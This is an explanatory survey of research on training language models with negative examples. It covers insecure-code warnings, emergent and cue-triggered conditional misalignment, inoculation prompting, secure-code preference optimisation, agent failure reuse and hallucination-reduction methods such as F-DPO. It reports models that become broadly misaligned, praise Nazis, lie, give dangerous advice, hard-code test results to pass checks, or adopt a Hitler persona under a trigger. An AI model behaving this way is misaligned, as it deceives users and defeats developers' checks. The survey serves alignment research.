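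Keeping bad text in the corpus also helps mainly when a later step uses it. In the 4chan experiment, it helped steering and DPO a great deal but supervised fine-tuning hardly at all. SafeBeam works best when markers have separated harmful from harmless text since the start of training. A developer who plans to release a base model without further treatment has little reason to keep abusive text.

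The case for removal is strongest for dangerous technical knowledge. A model doesn't need information on how to make a biological weapon to refuse to help with one, and Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which thorough filtering left models without knowledge of chosen technical topics. The artificial world of drugs suggests that this works only if the model can't reconstruct the missing facts from the remaining data. A long laboratory procedure is harder to reconstruct than a fact the model can get by reversing a statement it has seen.

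Nobody has published a controlled comparison of these choices at the size of a leading commercial model. The experiments here used models with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and the post-training was light. Tice and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and DPO, without the long reinforcement learning that leading companies now apply. Most of their safety data concerned toxic or dangerous requests rather than deception by an AI. More relevant post-training might shrink or remove the differences between their models.

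Tice and colleagues' questions had two options, so a model guessing at random would choose the bad action half the time. The default model's 45% and the 51% after training with bad examples throughout are both close to that. Only the models with bad examples added late chose the bad action clearly more often than chance. A model that chooses the good action on these questions may also behave differently when it has tools, a long task and a reason to cheat. Tice and colleagues say their models weren't capable enough for such tests.

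Model size may explain one conflict between results on training with stories about good AIs. Tice and colleagues tried adding fiction with kind, reliable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, but it worked much less well than documents about the specific situations in the test. They suspect that stories contain too much plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to generalize from them. Anthropic reports that stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, improved its own much larger models, even in tests that looked nothing like the stories.

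## Bad code and other examples shown with a warning

A developer can put an ordinary warning on a training example, such as "Do not do this" before faulty code, instead of a "good" or "bad" marker. Whether a model fine-tuned on such examples learns to avoid the fault depends largely on whether the warning is in text the model learns to write or in a prompt it only reads.

### Why a model copies both the warning and the code

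Suppose the bank's developer wants a coding assistant to stop building database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. The developer writes a training example whose prompt x asks for a function that looks up a customer by name. The answer starts with a warning w, "DO NOT USE: insecure", and continues with the faulty code b. Fine-tuning minimises

−log p(w | x) − log p(b | x, w)

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to start its answer with the warning, and the second falls as it becomes more likely to write the faulty code after the warning. No term covers secure code, because the example doesn't contain any. The model is trained to predict the word "not" like any other token.

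When a user later makes a similar request, the total chance of faulty code is

p(b | x) = p(w | x) × p(b | x, w) + p(no w | x) × p(b | x, no w)

In a made-up example, the untrained model starts 1% of its answers with a warning. It writes the faulty code in 50% of answers with a warning and 15% of those without, or about 15% of all answers. After training, it starts 80% of its answers with a warning and writes the faulty code in 95% of those. Even if the rate without a warning has fallen to 10%, the overall rate is now 78%.

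The developer could instead put the warning in the prompt, mask it from the training loss, and leave it out once the model is deployed. The model would then be trained to write the faulty code but not the warning, so the result would depend on how far that training generalizes to prompts without the warning.

### Thirty outputs per condition

Enkhbayar tested the version with the warning in the text. Each training set for Llama-3.2-3B mixed clean code with one kind of additional material, and the test prompts asked for code for tasks such as database queries and logins.

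| Additional training material | Outputs with vulnerable code | Outputs that repeat the warning |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.7% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Vulnerable code under a warning | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about vulnerabilities, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing mentions, for instance in fiction | 23.3% | 0% |
| More secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

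The model trained on warnings repeated them every time, as the formula would predict. A person reading the output would at least see the warning, but the warning wouldn't protect a system that runs the code automatically.

Enkhbayar gives no sample size, but every rate for vulnerable code is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. (The 12% doesn't fit that count.) If so, the warned model produced vulnerable code in 23 outputs and the unwarned model in 25. A sample that small can't show that the warning had no effect, since a warning that lowered the true rate by 20 percentage points could easily have given the same result. The increase from five outputs to 23 is much too large to be due to chance, but the changes after prose descriptions and extra secure code could be.

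The study also has a single author, covers only code and uses models of at most 3 billion parameters. A larger model might make better use of a warning. Mayne and colleagues found a similar result with documents that flag a claim as false, which makes the main finding less likely to be a fluke.

Enkhbayar's explanation is that models represent warning about a flaw and writing the flaw in the same way. In a second model, Gemma-2-2B, a feature associated with running code had an activation of 150 to 180 for vulnerable code, with or without a warning, and below 20 for secure code. But the model was writing vulnerable code both with and without the warning, so even a model that understood the warning might show this pattern.

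Asking the trained model to be secure, or to act as a security expert, didn't help. Telling it that its training might be compromised reduced the rate to zero, as did fine-tuning with the relevant features switched off. But one of the prompt tests started from a rate of only 7%, so it's unclear how these results relate to the 76.7%.

### When bad code affects more than code

Enkhbayar measured only whether models wrote vulnerable code. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training on such code can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests to which the assistant always replied with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the assistant didn't mention the flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad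 example is called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment and tests several remedies.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used a training set of 6,000 examples. The measured rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When prompts resembled coding tasks, the rate on the eight questions rose to 65%.

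Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. These models did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. The researchers hypothesized that a teacher's request explains the code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

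Together with Enkhbayar's result, this suggests that framing can limit how far a bad example generalizes without stopping the model from learning the example itself. But the two experiments measured different things and put the framing in different places. Enkhbayar didn't test for broad misalignment, which the warnings may have limited.

Nadaf's own results are a counterexample. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct models fine-tuned on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models fine-tuned on the version where the code was requested for teaching. The teaching request slightly reduced the push towards misaligned answers in the first training step, but this made no visible difference to what the models later wrote. Removing certain persona-related directions from the model's activations throughout training lowered the rate of broad misalignment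 from 27.7% to zero, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

Emergent misalignment also failed to appear consistently in most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In the runs where it appeared, models had already learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task at the last checkpoint before it became detectable. Stopping training early therefore prevents the broader misalignment but doesn't help a developer who wants to remove the insecure code, because the model has already learned to write it. Early stopping may also hide some of the misalignment. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of one of the two large models behaved much like the fully trained version.

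Small details of the data can matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in answer length. With lengths equalised, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign models.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting generalises the teaching control. The training prompts ask for the bad behaviour, and the developer leaves that request out when the model is used after training. Two teams published papers on the method in October 2025, with nearly the same title.

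In the simplest demonstration, *Inoculation Prompting* by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the model was trained on insecure code with a prompt that called the assistant malicious and evil, emergent misalignment almost disappeared. The model still wrote insecure code without that prompt, which strongly supports the idea that framing can limit broad misalignment while preserving the narrow behaviour being trained.

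The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, shows that a training prompt can also weaken the narrow lesson by describing it. They trained a Qwen model on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding the expected result. When the training prompts asked for hard-coding, the model later wrote more correct programs and fewer hard-coded ones than a model trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it wrote more correct programs than before training, although every training example was hard-coded. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it had still learned code syntax and how to follow instructions.

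A rough explanation is that an example changes the model less when the prompt already makes its tokens likely. Ordinary training raises a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. If a token in the insecure code has a probability of 0.05 after a neutral prompt, 1 − p is 0.95. If an instruction to write insecure code raises the probability to 0.8, 1 − p is only 0.2. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a coding prompt with no mention of a flaw gave no protection. It also fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that instructions which drew out more bad behaviour before training usually protected better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings.

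The explanation is incomplete, because the instructions worked on the Qwen model even though it had never cheated in response to them before training. The method is also sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the instruction much less effective. Early experiments suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training. Two of the six models also became more likely to misbehave when prompted to.

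Anthropic has nevertheless started using inoculation prompting to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which the technique reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in a realistic reinforcement learning set-up.

### Where the misalignment can return

If a model learns to misbehave only in a certain context, a similar context may bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and found it after every remedy they tested. The table shows how often models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, with and without a cue from training.

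| Model and training | Without the cue | With the cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% | A request to format the answer as Python text |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% | The same request |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% | A statement that the answer is for a class |

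The second row shows a much better result than the other two. Later training on harmless chats reduced the misalignment to 0.41%, a small fraction of the original rate. The result in the third row varies by model, since GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the teaching cue.

The cues that trigger behavior trained under an inoculation prompt can be surprisingly hard to predict. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, the model then almost never identified itself as Hitler, while a model trained without the instruction did so 31% of the time. When given the same instruction again, the first model did so nearly every time. Telling it never to adopt unexpected characters often had the same effect. Results varied a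 lot between runs, and another instruction had much narrower triggers. Still, a bank that trains its assistant under "write insecure code" should be careful about deploying it under "never write insecure code".

These experiments mostly used answers written by other models. After training on deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind the wrong answers lowered the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. Training on a model's own answers and including reasoning are both closer to the reinforcement learning in which MacDiarmid and colleagues succeeded.

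Another improvement is to show the model what it should do when nobody asks for the bad behaviour. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied datasets in which 95% of the examples combined something useful with something bad, such as sound decision support with dangerous medical advice. They added inoculation prompts to those examples and varied ordinary prompts to the clean 5%, then repeated the clean examples until they made up a quarter of the training. In all six settings, when prompts didn't request the bad behaviour, the resulting models showed it less often than models trained with plain inoculation, but more often than models trained only on clean examples.

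Mistakenly putting an inoculation prompt on a clean example did little harm, but mistaking a flawed example for a clean one made the bad behaviour noticeably more common. Developers should therefore add the prompt to any code whose quality they doubt.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, replaced the instruction with a new token, much like the marker tokens in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AIs may misbehave when the token is present but behave normally otherwise. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the model gave such advice 21% of the time without the token, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same prompts but not the documents. An ordinary inoculation prompt did better, and the result didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters.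 Prompts that resembled the training context also still brought back misalignment.

### Training on the repair

A developer who has both the flawed code and a repaired version can put the flawed code in the prompt, mask it and train the model only on the repair, instead of relying on framing. This teaches the model to fix code it has been shown, but the assistant also needs to write secure code from scratch.

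*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) describes training a model to explain the likely flaw and then write the secure code. The training text resembles Enkhbayar's examples with warnings but ends with secure code, so next-token training rewards the model for following a warning with a repair.

The researchers then add a penalty for the flawed version. Earlier work had used unlikelihood training for this, and preference methods such as DPO can also compare the two versions. But a flaw may occupy only a few tokens in a long program. In the bank's lookup function, the versions differ only where the code inserts the customer's name. The researchers' method, localized preference optimization, compares the versions automatically and applies the preference only to the tokens that differ. Its loss is

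−log σ(Δ − γ) − α × (log-probability of the other tokens in the secure answer)

where

Δ = β × [ (log-probability of the changed secure tokens) / |y⁺| − (log-probability of the changed flawed tokens) / |y⁻| ]

Here |y⁺| and |y⁻| are the lengths of the two versions, γ is the lead the secure version should have, and α and β set the strength of each part. The second term of the loss is ordinary training on the rest of the program. Without it, models learned to produce broken code, which can pass as secure because security scanners find no flaw in it.

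The method reduced security problems by 19% to 40% on four tests and improved results on two general coding tests by 3% to 10%. One of the security tests came from the same collection as the training data. GPT-4o wrote the nearly 10,000 pairs in that collection, and 37.4% of the versions meant to be secure still had security problems. One round of sending the scanners' findings back to GPT-4o reduced this to 12.7%. Two more rounds reduced it to 9.4% but made the code needlessly complicated, so the researchers settled on one round.

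Other methods have to balance security against working code. *DeepGuard* (2026) compares secure and vulnerable code during training and penalizes the model for moving too far from the original. Fewer programs worked when the penalty was too weak, and security improved less when it was too strong. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) trains separate sets of weight changes on secure and vulnerable answers, similar to Hamdan and Yuret's right-answer and wrong-answer models. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) instead trains the model on its own programs, which another model checks for vulnerabilities.

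Models still have a lot of room to improve on tests that check whether the same program both works and is secure. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that six models solved many of the tasks in one such test, CWEval, but often insecurely. On average, they produced a program that was both working and secure for fewer than half the tasks, even with ten attempts at each. *SecPI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reasoning models for security helped only modestly on BaxBench, which asks for complete web services, and attributes the low scores to training on short, self-contained problems.

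### Using the good parts of failed agent runs

Failed agent runs are harder to label than code because a single run can contain dozens of actions. Suppose a bank's agent has to refund a duplicate charge. It finds the right account and reads the statements correctly, but refunds the wrong payment. Training on the whole run would teach the mistake, and penalising the whole run would also discourage the good steps.

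The standard approach, rejection sampling fine-tuning, trains only on successful runs, which wastes a lot of usable material in the failed ones. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) checked 20 runs by hand and classed at most 24% of the steps in the unsuccessful ones as mistakes. Its method has another model judge each step, then trains the agent only on the steps that pass. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) tests the steps more directly by restarting the agent from points partway through a stronger model's failed run. If the agent can succeed from there, some of the earlier actions were probably useful.

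Agents can also learn to recover from mistakes. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025), a stronger model monitors the agent, identifies each wrong step and corrects it. The researchers keep only the successful runs and mask the wrong steps, so that the agent reads each mistake but learns only the correction.

*AgentHER* (2026) keeps the run unchanged and changes the goal. The bank agent's run is a bad answer to "refund the duplicate charge", but it may be a good demonstration of "refund the charge from 3 March". Two model judges must both be confident that the run achieves the new goal, and the run's own records must support every factual claim in it. Like inoculation prompting, this changes the request to match the output, but a user might legitimately make the new request.

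*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) keeps the failed run out of the training text. A teacher model reads the run and the reason it failed, then writes new examples of the right procedure for related tasks, including which tools to use, how to recover from an unhelpful action and when to stop. The teacher is told not to copy the answer to the original task. The agent never sees the mistake, so it can't imitate it, but what it learns depends on the teacher's diagnosis. If the teacher wrongly decides that the bank agent misread the statements, the new examples will teach more careful reading, and the agent may still refund the wrong charge.

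## Collections of hallucinations and training against them

Customers also ask the bank's assistant ordinary questions, and sometimes it makes up the answer. For example, a customer might ask what the bank charges for closing a savings account early. The assistant has no fee schedule and replies "$25", when the fee is $40. The reply is polite and breaks no safety rule, so a classifier trained on harmful requests isn't trained to flag it.

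Developers collect hallucinated answers like this one, but such answers are harder to reuse than jailbreaks. A request for another customer's PIN is harmful whichever model receives it, and the model should always withhold the PIN. Whether "$25" is a hallucination depends on what the bank charges, what the prompt contains and what the model learned in training. If the bank cuts the fee to $25, the stored label marking that answer as false becomes wrong. If the developer adds the fee schedule to the prompt, the right response changes from "I don't know" to "$40". The next model may also have learned the fee in training and make mistakes on other questions instead.

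*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes answers that contradict the prompt from answers that contradict the training data or the outside world. Examples of the first kind, such as a miscount of the letters in a word, remain valid longer because the prompt stored with the answer contains the evidence against it.

### How the catalogues are made

TruthfulQA, from 2022, is a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Researchers still use it, but it is now mostly of historical interest. Its questions have been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them, and post-training already reduces this kind of error. HaluEval, from 2023, consists largely of false answers that ChatGPT wrote on request. This is an easy way to get many examples, but the errors a model produces on request may differ from those it makes when answering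 normally.

Other collections start with real model answers. People compare each answer with its source and mark the exact words that the source doesn't support. In the bank's case, they would mark only "$25". This takes a lot of work, but it lets a developer penalise only the false words.

A program can detect some hallucinations in code. Models sometimes import software packages that don't exist, and a developer can find these by comparing the package names with a public registry. But if an attacker registers an invented name and publishes malicious code under it, the name will pass the check.

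The best public record of hallucinations that caused trouble comes from the courts. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. It has grown quickly:

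| Date | Decisions listed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 712, about 90% of them from that year | Bloomberg Government |
| May 2026 | 1,398 | Charlotin |
| October 2026 | 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States | Vaquill |

The December figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and the October one from Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor. A separate British count, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 in October, including suspected cases. These are counts of court decisions, so they rise when more people use AI and when judges check more citations, even if the models don't get worse.

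Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks, but some involve professionals. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that didn't exist. Charlotin records whether the material was fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented. Misrepresented material is the hardest to catch, since the case exists and a simple lookup will find it.

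The database is seriously incomplete as training data because most entries don't identify the AI tool and the prompt is usually unknown. A developer who wants to use an entry has to write a plausible legal question, give it to the current model and check whether the model makes a similar mistake.

### One invented fee, three training records

The developer can use the "$25" answer in three ways:

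| Use | Training record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected output | prompt: the fee question; chosen: a better answer; rejected: "$25" | Other wrong figures gain probability |
| Corrected answer | prompt: the fee question; completion: "$40" | The model learns to state fees it has no basis for |
| Case for "I don't know" | prompt: the fee question; completion: "I don't have the current fee" | The model learns to decline questions it can answer |

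Training on the correction carries a risk, even though it looks like the safest option because it is true. If nothing in the model's earlier training connects this bank to $40, training on the correction rewards the model for producing an exact figure without evidence, and it may do the same with the next question. Kalai and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them, so a developer who stopped measuring early would have seen only the improvement.

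Whether a correction or an "I don't know" is better therefore depends on the model. Developers can check by asking it the same question several times. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Scattered answers suggest that the model is guessing, so "I don't know" is a good response to train for that question. If it had given the right date twice and a wrong one once, a preference pair would make more sense, because the model would have some knowledge to strengthen. Developers have to sort the questions again for each new model.

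### Factuality-aware DPO

A preference pair helps reduce hallucinations only if the chosen answer is at least as accurate as the rejected one, and raters sometimes prefer the less accurate answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who prefers a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to a plain "Canberra". Ordinary DPO on this pair would train the model to repeat the mistake.

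Their method, F-DPO, starts with a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs and changes it in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer 0 for factual or 1 for hallucinated.
2. A language model rewrites correct answers to add two or three subtle errors, while keeping them fluent and confident.
3. The researchers select pairs so that each combination of labels is well represented.
4. Wherever the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, a program swaps them.

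The final set has 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them, the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated. Both answers are factual in another 15,000, and both are hallucinated in the remaining 10,000.

The researchers also change the loss. If d is the chosen answer's gain in log-probability minus the rejected one's, F-DPO uses

−log σ( β × (d − λ × Δh) )

where Δh is the rejected answer's label minus the chosen answer's, and λ is a penalty, set to 100 in the main experiments. After swapping, Δh is 1 when only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise, so the loss changes only for those 20,000 pairs.

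Suppose β is 0.1 and training has already raised d to 10 for the pair "$40" and "$25". The ordinary loss has fallen to 0.31, and the push on this pair is down to 27% of its maximum. With the penalty, the loss is 9.0 and the push is still above 99% of its maximum, and it stays strong until d approaches 100. F-DPO therefore keeps pushing hard on factual differences long after the push from ordinary DPO would have weakened, which also leaves more room for the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues described.

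The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini rated below 5 out of 10 for factuality. The last two columns are for AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 general requests.

| Model | Before | Plain DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
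| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

On held-out questions from the training collection, F-DPO beat plain DPO for every model and beat the original model in six cases out of seven. Plain DPO made five of the seven models worse, which supports the worry about raters who reward confidence. (The researchers' selection step affected how many misordered pairs the set contained, so ordinary preference data may do less harm.)

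On AlpacaEval the benefit nearly disappears. Four models improved slightly and three got slightly worse. There was little room for improvement, but the difference between the two tests also raises doubts about the first. Qwen3-8B supposedly hallucinated in 42.4% of its answers on the first test and 1.7% on AlpacaEval. The judge also rated 49% of its answers on the first test as not helpful enough, against 4% on AlpacaEval, so something other than false facts may have been wrong with them.

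The judge is the weakest part of the experiment. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model could score higher by learning to match GPT-4o-mini's ratings without becoming more factual. Those ratings correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample, which is good but doesn't rule this out. The factuality scores can also reflect whether a model refused a request rather than whether its answer was true. In one published example, a model agreed to write a guide to breaking an agency's encryption and got 1 out of 10 for factuality because the request was illegal. The model trained with F-DPO declined and got 9.

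The labelling instructions could even discourage honest admissions of uncertainty, because they require GPT-4o-mini to count vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. "I don't have the current fee" might therefore get the same label as a made-up answer of "$25".

TruthfulQA provides better evidence because its correct answers are fixed in advance. Qwen2.5-14B chose the right option on 50.0% of questions before training, 47.2% after plain DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. Fine-tuning the same model on factually correct answers lowered its score to 39.3%. The drop fits the warning about corrections, although Chaduvula and colleagues didn't test whether the model already knew the facts in those answers.

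Swapping and the penalty both help. For Qwen2.5-14B, the hallucination rate fell from 8.0% to 3.6% with swapping alone, 3.2% with the penalty alone, and 0.8% with both. The penalty works without swapping because it nearly removes the effect of mislabeled pairs on training. When the chosen answer is the hallucinated one, Δh is −1, so the formula adds 100 to d and the loss falls almost to zero. Swapping makes these pairs useful for training.

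The 10,000 pairs with two hallucinated answers are of doubtful value. Three of the five models tested did better with them, and the other two did better without them. Removing the pairs raised Qwen2.5-14B's rate from 0.8% to 2.4% but lowered Qwen2-7B's from 8.2% to 6.2%.

### Checking answers against a picture

Hallucinations are easier to collect and train against in models that describe pictures, because a program can check part of the description against the picture. The typical mistake is to mention things that usually belong in a scene but aren't in the picture, such as a sink in a kitchen that has none.

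In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) provoke this mistake deliberately. An object detector finds the sink and a program covers it, and this repeats until the detector no longer finds one. The model they plan to train then describes the altered picture ten times. If at least five descriptions mention a sink, they add the picture to the collection, so the collection reflects that particular model's habits.

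To make preference pairs, the model describes these pictures one sentence at a time, and the detector checks whether each object the model names is present. The chosen and rejected answers share an opening, but the chosen one continues with an accurate sentence and the rejected one with a sentence that mentions something absent, so training concentrates on the false sentence.

On a standard test, the new method reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 52.7% to 4.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model. An earlier method that also compared single sentences had reached 5.5%. The two methods differed more on the altered pictures. The original model mentioned the covered object in 68.6% of its descriptions, compared with 38.8% after training with the earlier method and 18.8% with the new one. When asked directly whether the object was visible, the newly trained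 model still wrongly said yes 28.1% of the time.

The detector limits what the method can teach. Yang and colleagues restricted it to 80 kinds of object, and it checks only whether an object is present, not its colour or what it is doing. If the detector misses a real sink, the method labels a correct sentence mentioning the sink as rejected.

They also tried changing the picture while keeping the description the same, training the model to assign a good description a higher probability with the original picture than with the altered one. Adding such pairs to the earlier method's data cut the hallucination rate on the standard test from 5.5% to 1.5%, but accuracy on a general question-answering test fell from 78.4% to 77.0%. The trained model also tended to write shorter, more cautious descriptions, probably because the training makes the whole description less probable even when only part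 of the picture is covered. If only the sink in a kitchen is covered, for example, the model is also penalised for mentioning the stove, which is still visible.

Preference training can also neglect information that the developer adds to help. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, studied pairs that came with a picture, a question and an accurate caption. They measured how strongly a trained model preferred the accurate answer with the caption, then took the caption away and measured again:

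gain = preference with the caption − preference without it

For DPO and two of its variants, the gain was usually close to zero. Models with higher gains hallucinated less. The researchers therefore added −log σ(gain) to the loss. They also added ordinary DPO on the version without a caption, so that the model couldn't increase the gain simply by doing worse on that version.

| Training of Qwen2-VL-2B | Descriptions with an absent object | Mentions of objects that were absent |
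|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 8.3% |
| DPO without captions | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| DPO with captions | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| DPO with captions and both added terms | 1.6% | 1.0% |

Adding either term alone gave worse results than DPO with captions, at 3.3% and 3.5% in the first column. "Context blindness" is a stronger phrase than the experiment supports. The researchers removed the caption but left the picture in place, so a model that processed the picture well might have gained little from the caption. Captions did help during training, cutting the rate from 6.0% to 2.5%.

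Reasoning before answering doesn't stop models from hallucinating. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two image models with written reasoning hallucinated more than the model they were built on and attended less to the picture. When the reasoning mentioned something absent from the picture, the answer usually did too, while accurate reasoning almost always led to an accurate answer. Their preference pairs therefore include the reasoning, which a stronger model corrects for the chosen version. The rejected versions are the model's original output and two that the researchers provoke, one by masking parts of the picture and the other by prompting the model to rely on its expectations.

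### Does scoring teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that collecting more hallucinations does not address much of the cause. In their account, pretraining makes some errors nearly unavoidable, and developers then score models in ways that reward guessing.

The argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with recognising them. Take a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. A program uses the language model as a classifier, accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. If |V| is the number of valid ones, then

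rate of false output ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces statements above that threshold and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make it small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So if the classifier misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays, roughly 20% or more of the birthday statements the model writes will be wrong.

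Some facts also follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from others. For these, the researchers derive a minimum error rate from the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in it appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts seen only once gives an estimate of how many others the text never mentioned.

This limits what a catalogue of errors can do, because correcting a thousand wrong birthdays won't teach a model anyone else's. The examples could teach it when to say "I don't know", and a base model that did so consistently would not be bound by the minimum error rate. But most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the answer "$25" has a 30% chance of being right, a model can expect 0.3 points for guessing and 0 for saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular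 benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

They propose putting a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so guessing "$25" at 30% confidence has an expected score of −1.8. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold matters because different uses call for different amounts of caution. A quiz app might set it at zero and a bank at 0.9, and the same model could do well at both.

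The same incentive arises in reinforcement learning when an automatic check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of benchmarks and adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so reward models and models trained with DPO can learn that preference.

The argument is convincing as a description of incentives, but it is less clear how far better scoring would reduce hallucination, because the evidence consists of proofs and a survey of benchmarks rather than tests on models trained under both rules. A developer can already penalise wrong answers in its own training, but its model would then abstain more and score lower on public leaderboards than an otherwise identical model that guessed.

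Negative examples are still useful despite this objection, because a developer needs questions that a model gets wrong in order to apply the penalty. The objection does suggest that those questions are more useful than the stored wrong answers, since a developer can have each new model answer them and score the results.

### Fewer errors or fewer answers

Current models still don't signal their guesses well. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study from November, found that models expressed doubt in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so an expression of doubt was only a weak sign that an answer was wrong.

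The study's figures imply that about 44% of all answers were wrong, a rate that is high partly because of questions deliberately written without necessary context. If a developer withheld every hedged answer, about 17% of the answers would be removed, and 40% of the rest would still be wrong. Over a third of the withheld answers would have been right.

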